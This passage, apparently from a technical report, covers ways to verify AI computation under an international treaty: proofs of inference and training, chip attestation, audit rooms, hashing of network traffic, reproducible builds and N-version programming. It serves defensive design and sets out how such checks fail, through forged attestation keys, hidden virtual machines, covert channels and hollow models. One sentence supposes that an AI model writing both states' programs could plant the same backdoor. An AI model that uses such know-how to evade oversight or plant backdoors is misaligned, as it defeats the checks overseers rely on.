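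Freivalds's check relies on exact arithmetic. The two sides of the check add different numbers in different orders, so an honest result can fail if the computer rounds intermediate results. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to integers. Solberg's version gives every rounding step and every random choice exactly one correct result, and the server must run that version for its users. Proofs therefore need an agreed specification at least as strict as the one for bit-for-bit reruns.

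The conversion can change the model noticeably. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most probable token at 86.3 percent of positions. The converted versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

### What proofs cost in 2026

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a rerun of zkLLM's public code on a different version of the chip, at a speed that would take about 25.5 minutes for a full model, so such timings depend heavily on the setup.

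Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's company, MoonMath.ai, released Sable. Solberg compares the three:

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active weights | 13 billion | 16 billion | 32.5 billion |
| Tokens | 2,048 | 24 texts of 1,024 | 4,096 |
| GPU | A100 | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
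| Proving time | 803 s | 223 s | 92.5 s |
| Time per billion active weights and thousand tokens | 30.2 s | 0.56 s | 0.69 s |
| Hides the weights | yes | yes | no |

Newer chips account for part of the improvement. Sable's proof took 50 times as long as running the integer model, and about 90 times as long as running an ordinary 8-bit version in fast software. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A rerun takes no more computation than the original run, so it still takes far less than a proof.

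Checking Sable's proof, however, took only 19 seconds on one processor core and did not require the weights. This would suit a country that wants to check an openly available model but has no AI chips. Sable is unsuitable for secret models because its proofs reveal some intermediate values, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights.

FlashProve hides the weights but proves less than Sable. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most probable continuation of a text. It does not check random sampling, and if the server cuts a reply short, the truncated reply passes as a complete one. Sable's proofs cover every generated token, the sampling and the stopping point.

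Random sampling makes even these costs manageable. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per proof, 3,200 proofs would cost about 205 dollars. If proving time grows in proportion to active weights and tokens, Cankaya's typical audit would keep 12 to 15 GPUs busy all day at Sable's speed, compared with about 670 at zkLLM's. The number could be several times higher for some models, since Sable took much longer per active weight on a small mixture-of-experts model. For a secret model, proving may still be easier than finding a place where both rivals would accept a rerun.

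A valid proof does not show that the declared model was worth running. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of inference with little computation, so proofs are weak evidence of how much computation was done.

### Lighter proofs with weaker guarantees

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) proposes checking only a small part of each run. The prover commits to all the intermediate values with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks an output number at random, asks for the numbers that went into it, and checks the sum using the agreed weights. It then picks one of those numbers at random and repeats the check one layer back, until it reaches the original input.

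Following a path works better than checking scattered numbers because every path crosses all the layers. When a prover uses a different model, the differences often appear only in the later layers, so a random check near the beginning would probably miss them.

This reduced the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In the experiments, the method detected every substitute model that behaved very differently from the agreed one, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. But Anchuri and colleagues only conjecture that forgery is hard in general. Their method also reveals the values it checks. It seems better suited to checking companies that answer many requests and would face penalties for cheating than to checking a state that needs to falsify only one verdict.

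### Proofs of training

Training is much harder to prove because it involves millions of steps, each of which also updates the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports measured proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for one 512-token challenge, on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes proving only random parts of a large training run. The trainer commits to its method, data and starting weights, and hashes selected intermediate values at every step. An auditor's devices separately hash the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks a step, and the trainer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen entries are correct. By the same sampling formula, if 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the probability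 that 4,605 checks miss them all is about 10<sup>-20</sup>.

The proposal combines measurements with forecasts:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making training repeat exactly | 1.6% to 8.2% slower | test with 7 billion weights on eight H100s |
| Hashing with an optimized kernel | 0.5% to 1.5% slower | estimate |
| Total slowdown with 405 billion weights | about 2% to 10% | projection |
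| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | projection |

The total includes the slowdown of training but not the work of producing the proofs. It also assumes that chips do not split the sums within a layer among themselves, although in many large training runs they do. With current software, making those split sums repeatable can reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent.

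Unlike most proof systems, this one would prove the chip's actual floating-point arithmetic, including each rounding, so the training still has to repeat bit for bit. The riskiest part is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody had demonstrated such a proof for even a million weights. Their survey includes VeriLoRA, which proved single fine-tuning steps on a 13-billion-weight model in about 250 seconds each, but VeriLoRA used fixed-point arithmetic and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

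## Should rivals trust a chip's own report or rerun the work?

Attestation is a chip's signed report on the software it is running. A verifier who believes the report does not have to repeat the work or see the model, which suits a customer who trusts the chip's maker. Attestation is much weaker between rival states, because anyone who controls the maker's keys can forge a report. Rivals have better reason to rely on reruns, in which each side can use machines it trusts, and to treat attestation as an extra check. They can rerun even a secret model without agreeing on a chip that both trust, but they have to guard the room where the rerun takes place.

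### How a chip signs its report

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how this works in trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected parts of a computer that even its operator should not be able to read or alter. Suppose State A wants to show State B that a server runs only the agreed log-checking software. The steps are:

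1. During manufacture, the maker builds a unique secret key into the chip. It also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips.
2. When the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running record.
3. State B sends a new random number. The chip puts this number, the record and its firmware version into a report, and signs the report.
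4. State B checks the report's signature against the chip's certificate, and the certificate against the maker's public key. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, so that State A cannot reuse an old report, and that the record matches the agreed software.

Real chips use several keys, each of which vouches for the next, but the chain always leads back to the maker.

With H as the hash formula, the record grows like this:

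```
record = 0
record = H(record, H(firmware))
record = H(record, H(operating system))
record = H(record, H(log-checking program))
```

Software can add to the record but not overwrite it. If State A starts a modified operating system, the system cannot remove its own hash from the record, so the final record will not match the expected one, whatever runs afterwards.

A GPU has its own key and certificate. A program on the server's main processor collects the GPU's report during start-up and adds it to the server's report. The two chips also encrypt the data passing between them.

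State B still has to know which record to expect. The surest way is for State B to compile the agreed source code and hash the result, so attestation also depends on a small rerun. This works only if compiling the same code twice produces exactly the same file. Gloria Z notes that it often does not, because some parts of compilation depend on the machine used.

The record also has to include everything that affects the software's behaviour. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI processing and warned repeatedly about settings that the record might leave out. If State A can change a setting after start-up without changing the record, it can alter what the program does and still send a valid report.

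### Continuous coverage and secrecy

A verifier who relies on reruns checks a sample of the work afterwards, while attested software can monitor all of it. For example, the agreed program could log every request, and the chip's report would show that the server had started that program. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the chips sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code, model and data produced the result. To stop the prover from leaving certificates out, they would design each chip so that it cannot start without the approved system software.

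Attestation also protects secrets. State B needs only the report and the source code, so the weights and the users' requests can stay in State A. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services on this principle to show customers that the companies cannot read their data. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

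A report can cover less than it appears to, because a server can run several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, and the report describes only one. The operator could start a second virtual machine with a different model, and the first would not detect it. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the operator hid 1 percent of that capacity, it could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 116 days. That number of operations is the strict limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. State B would therefore need a report that covers the whole chip, or outside measurements such as power use.

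Attestation also does not show that the arithmetic was right. A GPU with one of the silent faults that ByteDance found would start the approved software and sign a valid report, then give a wrong answer. A rerun on another chip would reveal the error.

### Who controls the keys

The most serious objection to relying on a chip's own report between rivals is that the chip's maker could help one side forge it. Anyone who can copy a chip's key, or get the maker to certify a new one, can sign a report for any software without having the chip. Suppose the maker is a company in State A, and State A's government orders it to certify one extra key. State A could then run a forbidden model and use an ordinary computer to sign reports that the server is running the log checker. Every signature would be valid, so State B could not discover the fraud by checking the signatures.

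Gloria Z considers this an open problem. One option is to require signatures from several parties, so that no single company can forge a report. Another is to derive each chip's identity from tiny random differences in its circuits, which the maker does not choose. Cankaya accepts such identities as an extra defence against tampering but would not rely on them alone.

The buyer of a foreign chip may also distrust its maker. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors (hidden functions that an outsider could use) in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any. In May 2025, a US senator had introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. A state that suspects the maker of helping a foreign government track its chips is unlikely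 to accept that maker's signature as proof of treaty compliance.

### Hidden circuits and physical attacks

Inspecting a chip may not reveal whether it has been sabotaged. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the impurities that control how its transistors conduct. The change adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, so it would be very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single inspection method gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

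Experience in nuclear arms control gives little reason to expect that rivals could trust an AI chip's own report. Cankaya writes that researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI chips are far more complex, with billions of transistors each.

A state that owns the chips can also attack them physically. Makers designed TEEs mainly to keep out other software, including software run by a dishonest system administrator. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that undermined the leading TEEs, and a government with its own data centre would have far more time and equipment than those researchers did. It could practise on chips that no inspector sees and use an attack in a monitored data centre only once it worked reliably.

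Known software weaknesses are also common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD products for confidential computing and secure identity. Makers can fix many such flaws with an update, but not those in the silicon. If a silicon flaw meant replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, it would cost $120 billion.

Attestation also depends on the mathematics behind the signatures. If someone found a way to forge one type of signature, chipmakers could use another type in new chips, but chips already in use may have the old type built in.

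Gloria Z is more hopeful about the long term. AI companies have a commercial reason to improve TEEs because they want to sell private services, and projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish security chip designs for anyone to examine. Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to AI chips that two rival states could both trust, and instead build systems that do not need them. Cankaya's advice seems better for an agreement that has to work within a few years. Published designs help, but a state would still have to confirm that the factory followed them.

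### Three ways to check a secret model

When both states have the model, each can rerun the work on its own chips without relying on the other's. A secret model is harder to check, because the prover will not send the weights abroad and the verifier will not accept a result from the prover's machine.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes an arrangement in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware. All traffic to and from the prover's chips passes through a device belonging to the verifier, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. There are three ways to do this without revealing the model:

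- The prover reruns the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.
- The verifier reruns it inside an enclosure that the prover controls.
- The prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof, and nobody reruns anything.

The aim is to limit how much secret information the outputs could carry. If a permitted computation gives a token probability p, the token carries −log<sub>2</sub>(p) bits that the computation does not explain. At a probability of 99 percent, that is about 0.0145 bits, or 14.5 bits over a thousand tokens. At 50 percent, it is one bit per token, which is enough to hide a short message in every reply. An exact rerun predicts every token with certainty, so the unexplained information is zero bits.

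If the prover's machine does the work, the verifier has to be sure that nobody has tampered with it to produce the desired answer. If the verifier's machine does the work, as in the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose, the prover has to be sure that it cannot send the weights to the verifier.

### Recording the traffic

Cankaya's design, published as a working draft in June 2026, puts machines from both sides in the same room. The design needs a reliable record of what the data centre did, which devices on the cables provide.

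Suppose State A runs a secret model in a data centre on its own territory. State B installs a small device on each optical fibre that connects a group of servers to the outside. The device hashes everything that passes, without interpreting it, and sends only the hashes to State B. State A keeps the original data, along with a list of what each part contains. The hashes serve as commitments to that data.

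State A will worry that State B's device might send out more than hashes. The two states can prevent this with a fibre splitter, a piece of fused glass that copies a beam of light into two fibres. It contains no electronics, so either side can examine it under a microscope. One copy of the outgoing signal goes to State A, which calculates the same hashes from its own data and checks that the message contains nothing else.

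State B's device could still hide information in the exact timing or shape of the light pulses. State A therefore receives the signal on its own equipment and resends it as fresh pulses at slightly different times. A second splitter returns a copy to State B's device, which checks that State A has not changed the hashes. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, calls it the "Glass Perimeter" because light and glass are the only connection between the two sides' electronics.

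Network traffic also contains numbers that computers normally choose at random, such as those that identify a connection. State A could use them to smuggle results out of the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four colleagues propose that both sides generate these numbers together, as in a joint coin toss, and replace the originals with them. They estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

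### The audit room

The rerun takes place in a sealed audit room inside State A's data centre, so the weights never leave. The room contains at least three separate sets of machines, including one that State A trusts, one that State B trusts and one that a third party trusts. The sets should have different suppliers, hardware and software, so that one hidden flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

An audit has five steps:

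1. State B chooses some hashes at random and sends them into the room over a one-way link.
2. State A supplies the matching data, the weights and the details needed for an exact rerun, such as the batch size.
3. Each set of machines checks the data against the hashes and reruns the computation.
4. The machines compare their results, and also check whether the work was allowed under the treaty.
5. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room through splitters, so that both states see exactly what goes out.

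State A fails the audit if it cannot produce data that match the hashes. If the rerun gives a different output, either State A's description was false or a technical fault occurred, and the states investigate. If the machines produce different results from one another, no verdict is released. The states could then use the search described earlier to find the step where the results first differed.

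Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle in a system called CIVET, which analyses a warhead's radiation measurements with software that both sides developed together. Inspectors see only whether the warhead passed, because the measurements would reveal its design.

### A fast machine that does not know the answer

Rerunning a large model quickly requires an AI chip, which is too complicated for either state to inspect fully. State B may not make such chips itself. Cankaya therefore divides the work between a simple device that State B trusts and an untrusted fast machine.

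The simple device sends the fast machine the weights and the inputs, but not the output that State A claimed. It then compares the fast machine's result with the claim. If State A has tampered with the fast machine to make it confirm false claims, the machine still lacks the false output it would need to return. It is most likely to match an honest claim if it does the calculation correctly.

This works only if the answer is hard to guess. The log check has two possible answers, so a dishonest machine could always return "consistent". The simple device should therefore compare a long list of the model's internal numbers instead of the final word, as Cankaya does in his example.

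The trusted device can be very small because it only has to compare data and control what goes in and out. TrustGuard, an academic project, built a prototype of a similar device that checks an untrusted processor's results before releasing them. The prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for experts to check its logic mathematically. TrustGuard assumes everyone trusts this one device, whereas Cankaya gives each side its own.

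### When both sides depend on one chip maker

Hiding the answer does not help if the original chip and the fast machine contain the same backdoor. Suppose one company made both, and its chips change the model's answer whenever a certain phrase appears in the input. The two runs would give the same wrong answer, bit for bit. This is a common-mode failure, in which a single fault affects all copies in the same way, so comparing them does not reveal it.

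Baker and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors could compromise reruns on the prover's type of chip. The verifier's safest option is to convert the code to run on its own hardware or to imitate the prover's chip in software. One expert they interviewed warned that imitating an AI chip takes about 10,000 times as much computation and is practical only at very small scales. Cankaya's estimate for his daily audit used a factor of at least ten. The gap may be partly because Cankaya imitates only the arithmetic that affects the result. At the higher figure, the typical daily audit described earlier would need about 30,000 processors instead of 30.

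The states could reduce the computation needed by imitating the chip for only a few of the sampled requests. This would soon expose a backdoor that changed many answers, but it would probably miss one triggered only by a rare phrase.

Relying on one chip maker still weakens reruns less than it weakens attestation. The maker can defeat attestation just by misusing a key, but to defeat a rerun, someone would have to plant a flaw in the chips in advance, and that flaw would have to produce a useful wrong answer for a model and an input that may not exist yet.

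### Guards, leaks and false alarms

Reruns still require physical security. In Cankaya's design, both states monitor who enters the data centre and which equipment they touch. Sensors scan for radio or sound signals that could carry data past the devices on the cables, and inspectors examine random samples of the equipment. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept all this only if it costs less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 percent.

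This kind of guarding has precedents. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors had a similar post in Utah.

The audit room needs the strictest protection because State B's machines handle State A's secrets there. For ordinary servers, Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden signals below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, stealing an 8-billion-weight model in 16-bit format would take about four years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. The room may need only three racks of equipment, so the states can guard it much more carefully than a whole data centre.

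State B's machine could leak information by deliberately reporting a wrong result, because the missing verdict would give State B one bit about the data inside. The states would have to agree on how many such failures to allow before they investigate. Cankaya also lists problems he has not solved, including how to install the equipment securely and how to power it.

One reader of the draft also objected online that the states still have to track chips in a way both trust, because the system cannot monitor a data centre that State B does not know exists. Cankaya agreed and said that the solution is more political than technical. Another reader argued that requiring exact reruns would force operators to freeze or rebuild all their software. After Cankaya described his tests and DeepSeek's deterministic software, this reader dropped the objection for inference but not for training.

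The same critic had a stronger objection about false alarms. Besides repeating the calculation, the audit room may use AI inspectors to judge whether a request broke the treaty, for example by asking for help with a cyberattack. These inspectors will sometimes flag innocent users. If that happens often, State B will learn to ignore the warnings, and State A can hide real violations among them. An exact rerun cannot fix this because it confirms only what the model wrote, not whether the treaty allowed it.

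### Using both methods

Baker and colleagues do not ask states to choose between attestation and outside checks. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features inside the AI chips
- devices that record network traffic
- sensors such as power meters, combined with partial reruns
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Any single layer of verification, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement alone, but several layers together are harder to defeat. The security features of current AI chips are probably breakable, though they might still be good enough.

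Attestation and reruns work well together because they have different weaknesses. The chip's maker can forge an attestation, but a forged signature does not help the prover pass a rerun. Reruns cover only a sample of requests, while attestation can cover all of them. If State A signs false certificates for a thousand requests, State B can pick some at random and rerun them in the audit room. To pass, State A would need outputs that really came from the declared model, as well as the maker's help. Neither method covers work that State A runs without a certificate, but the power meters and network devices can help detect it.

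### Servers that both sides install

A much simpler arrangement may be enough for a model that is not secret. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* (December 2025) suggests putting the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland. For each GPU, an American and a Chinese technician would together set up a server that runs only a known model. The note mainly covers cryptographic methods for proving what a GPU has done, and it uses the Greenland example to question whether anyone needs them for this purpose.

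The two states could do the same for their log check. Each technician would see which software and weights went onto the server, so neither state would have to trust a report signed with the maker's key. They would then seal the server and guard it together. State A would have to send its logs there, and it might refuse if they revealed military secrets. The technicians also could not rule out a backdoor in the chip.

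A single shared server also gives the states only one result, so a faulty chip would mislead both. But because both hold the model, each can take the log and the server's answer home and rerun the check on a chip it bought itself.

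## Is it safer to run one implementation or several?

If both states run the same program, a defect or backdoor in it can give them matching wrong answers. Programs that the states write separately are much less likely to share a backdoor, but honest runs of them may disagree. For the log check, it is probably safest for both states to run one agreed program and for each to check it with a second program that it wrote itself to the same exact specification. This protects better against sabotage than against honest mistakes, because programmers working separately often make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

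### From source code to the file that runs

Experts from both states can read the agreed program's source code. Before a chip can run the program, a compiler must translate that code into machine code, which is very hard for people to read. State B therefore needs evidence that the machine code came from the source its experts read.

Reproducible builds provide this evidence. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the operating systems Debian, Tails and NixOS among the projects that have put substantial work into this. Their developers worry that someone could break into the computer that builds their software and add malicious code, which nobody would find by reading the source. Anyone who rebuilt the program independently would get a different file and notice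 the problem. The two states could each compile the log checker and compare hashes before using it.

This check has a gap. If both states use the same corrupt compiler, they get the same corrupt file.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this problem famous in a lecture. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explains how he planted a backdoor that left no trace in any source code:

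1. He changed a compiler so that it recognized the source code of Unix's login program and added a backdoor to it. Besides the user's real password, the login program would then accept one that Thompson knew.
2. He made the compiler also recognize its own source code. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both changes into the new version.
3. He compiled and installed this compiler, then deleted both changes from its source code.

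After that, the source code of both programs was clean, but every new compiler inherited the changes from the one that compiled it. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who run code they do not trust. He added that the same trick would work in other programs that process code, and even in a chip's built-in microcode, where it would be harder to find.

Criminals have since attacked programmers' tools on a large scale, though with a simpler method. In 2015, they persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The security company FireEye estimated that the counterfeit added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps.

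### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, describes a way to detect Thompson's attack with a second compiler. He developed it from a short suggestion by the programmer Henry Spencer. Suppose the states want to check a compiler whose maker says it compiled itself from published source code. The test has three steps:

1. Compile the published source with an unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler.
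2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result of step 2 with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The compiler from step 1 will have different machine code from the suspect one, because unrelated compilers translate the same source differently. But if the suspect compiler follows its published source, both should produce the same output from the same input, so the result of step 2 should match the suspect compiler exactly. It will not match if the suspect compiler contains Thompson's changes, because the published source does not contain them.

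Wheeler proved formally that the test works if certain assumptions hold. The unrelated compiler must be able to compile the source code, and the compiler that the source describes must be deterministic. The unrelated compiler and the machine used for the test must not contain a trick that affects this test. They may be slow, or even malicious in other ways.

The last assumption suits rival states because each can run the test with a compiler it chose or wrote itself, so neither has to trust the other's. An attacker would have to corrupt every compiler used in the test, and the states can choose those compilers after the attack.

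Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted. Other programmers have used the method on a small compiler called GNU Mes, which they rebuilt on three operating systems with three versions of GCC, and got identical files. Wheeler considers this only limited evidence because the versions of GCC are closely related. The programmers later used an unrelated compiler too.

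A compiler that passes may still have a backdoor in its published source, so someone has to read that source. The test also requires access to the source, and Nvidia does not publish the source of the program that turns kernels into final machine code. States that use Nvidia chips would have to check that program's output another way, such as by emulating the chip. Comparing physical chips is even harder, for the reasons given in the previous section.

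### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

The states could apply the same idea to the log checker and each write their own version. In this approach, called N-version programming, engineers run several versions of a program and compare the results, hoping that the versions will fail on different inputs.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that the programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed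 on the same input 1,255 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), compared with about 127 if their failures had been independent.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the casual methods of the experiment's student programmers and said that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the method Avizienis published. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a process much like the one the critics preferred, which also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics had taken part in that study. This evidence fairly convincingly settles the narrow question of whether versions fail independently.

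Separate versions can be useful even if their failures are not independent. When three of Knight and Leveson's programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.07 to 0.004 percent. If the failures had been independent, it would have fallen to about 0.00015 percent.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected that two programs can fail on the same input and still give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson count this as a failure because the system produces no usable result. The distinction matters more for treaties than it did for missile software, because a visible disagreement is much better for two states than a false match. The log checker can output only two words, so if both programs are wrong, their verdicts match. The states should therefore also compare the probabilities, which are less likely to match by accident.

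AI systems have made it much cheaper to write several versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected by chance.

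Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but for some triangles a smaller circle also contains the points. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419.

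These experiments tested honest mistakes, which programmers share because some problems are hard or some instructions are unclear. If a saboteur hides a backdoor in State A's program, to be triggered by a secret phrase, State B's programmers will not write the same backdoor by accident. But if both states had the same AI model write their programs, that model could in principle put the same backdoor in both.

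### How Bitcoin split in 2013

Blockchains are the largest working example of computers checking one another by repeating the same calculations. If the computers disagree, the network splits and each group continues its own version of the ledger.

Bitcoin's network split on 11 March 2013, when older and newer versions of its software disagreed about whether to accept a block, which is a group of transactions. *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) traces the split to the database that older versions used. The database locks parts of its file while changing them, and the usual setting allowed 10,000 locks. Block 225,430 affected over 5,000 transactions at once and needed more locks than that, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork*. Older versions rejected the block, but the new version, 0.8, accepted it because it used a different database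 without this limit.

About 60 percent of the mining power was running the new version, so the split would not have ended by itself. Two large groups of miners went back to version 0.7, although this cost them a lot of money, and the older versions' ledger eventually overtook the other. During the split, someone spent the same coins twice to see whether it was possible. The developers temporarily limited the size of blocks while users upgraded, and in August the network accepted a block that computers without the fix could not process.

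The new version had handled the block as intended, but the developers chose the old behaviour because every computer could follow it. *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* (Narayanan, 2015) credits the quick recovery to centralized decisions by a few capable developers. Rival states have no such group, so they would have to agree in advance which program to fall back on.

Using only one version would not have removed the problem, because the number of locks a block needed depended on how each computer had arranged its data on disk. Two computers with identical software could also have reached different results. AI servers have a similar weakness when they reuse cached results from earlier requests.

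### How Ethereum split in 2016

On 24 November 2016, Ethereum's two main programs, Geth and Parity, computed different results for block 2,686,351. Both had recently begun deleting empty accounts when a transaction touched them. Ethereum users pay for computation in units called gas, and if a transaction runs out of gas, the software undoes the transaction's changes. When a transaction in this block ran out of gas, Parity restored the deleted accounts and Geth did not.

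Geth developer Nick Johnson told CCN, in *Ethereum's Blockchain Accidentally Splits*, that the written standard did not specify which was right and that nobody had written a test for the case. According to ethos.dev, someone had raised the question about an earlier draft of the standard.

Geth's developers released a fix the same day. Buterin (2016), in *Security alert [11/24/2016]*, estimates that miners had added about 165 blocks to the ledger they then abandoned. Parity had a smaller bug of the same kind, and Geth's fix copied Parity's behaviour. Geth developer Péter Szilágyi, quoted in CoinDesk's *How Developers Are Responding to Ethereum's Unexpected Fork*, said this would avoid rewinding the ledger. Under the current standard in Ethereum Improvement Proposals, a failed transaction also reverses its deletions, except for one transaction in an earlier block, where the account stayed deleted.

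Ethereum split again in November 2020, this time between versions of the same program. *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem* (karalabe, 2020) explains that Geth's developers had quietly fixed a bug that July. Someone later triggered it on purpose, and computers running the old version produced different results from those that had the fix.

Buterin recommends that exchanges and other users with a lot at stake run several programs and stop automatically if these get more than about ten blocks out of sync. This would suit the log check too, since a state can usually wait a few hours for a verdict. The splits of 2013 and 2016 were disruptive, but people noticed them quickly because the programs disagreed, which would not have happened if every computer had shared the same defect.

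### What the states could build separately

For an AI model, the states can build quite a lot separately and still get identical bits:

| Part | What can differ | What must stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | the compiler itself and many of its speed settings | the order of additions, and whether a multiplication and an addition share one rounding |
| Kernel library | the code, and how it loads data | where the kernel splits each sum, and the precision of partial totals |
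| Chip | the maker and design, if the software avoids or imitates the chip's own matrix arithmetic | the result of every rounding |
| Test suite | all the tests | the specification they test |

Yang and colleagues explain that a kernel can fetch data further in advance, or have some groups of threads only load data while others calculate, without changing the order of additions. Two teams can therefore each optimize their own code. Yang and colleagues also found a bug in cuBLAS while rebuilding it, which shows that writing a second version can expose errors in a widely used first one.

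A state could also keep one version simple enough for experts to read and a faster one for everyday use. Karim found that the integer engine's simple version gave the same hash as its faster versions, whether they ran on one thread or sixteen.

The chips can differ too, at least for some models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) comes with software that can repeat any step of a model's training, bit for bit, on Nvidia GPUs, Apple's chips, and ordinary x86 and ARM processors. This covers more kinds of hardware than the matches described earlier.

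Each state should write its own tests, because a shared set would miss the same faults in every implementation. Separately written tests may still miss the same faults. Knight and Leveson cite a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers. Random tests may help. Andresen suggests that running large numbers of random transactions on Bitcoin's test network might have revealed the lock problem earlier.

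### What the specification must settle

The two states have to share one specification, so a mistake in it can still give both the same wrong answer. The specification also has to be more detailed than it would for a single shared program, where the code settles any question the text leaves open. In the missile problem, for example, Ron and colleagues found that the text allowed two ways of measuring an angle. The two are equivalent in exact mathematics, but with the required tolerance they sometimes gave different answers near the limit.

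Besides the weights, seeds and inputs, the specification for the log checker should cover:

- **Arithmetic:** the order and rounding of every sum, and the exact results of functions such as exponentials
- **Text:** how the program turns a log into tokens, including unusual characters, and which word it chooses in a tie
- **Stored data:** whether each run starts with an empty cache
- **Limits:** the longest log the program accepts, and what it reports if it runs out of memory
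- **Errors:** what the program undoes and what it keeps when a step fails
- **Updates:** the day on which both states switch versions, even for a small bug fix

The limits and errors are easy to forget because they rarely matter, but they caused the splits of 2013 and 2016. The states should also agree on test logs for these cases, with the expected result of each.

They also need a rule for old verdicts that a later correction would change. Ethereum's developers kept a wrong result because changing it would have disturbed the rest of the ledger. The log checks do not depend on one another in this way, so the states can correct an old verdict without redoing the others. They should correct it if the mistake hid a violation.

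## Does a matching rerun show that the model can be trusted?

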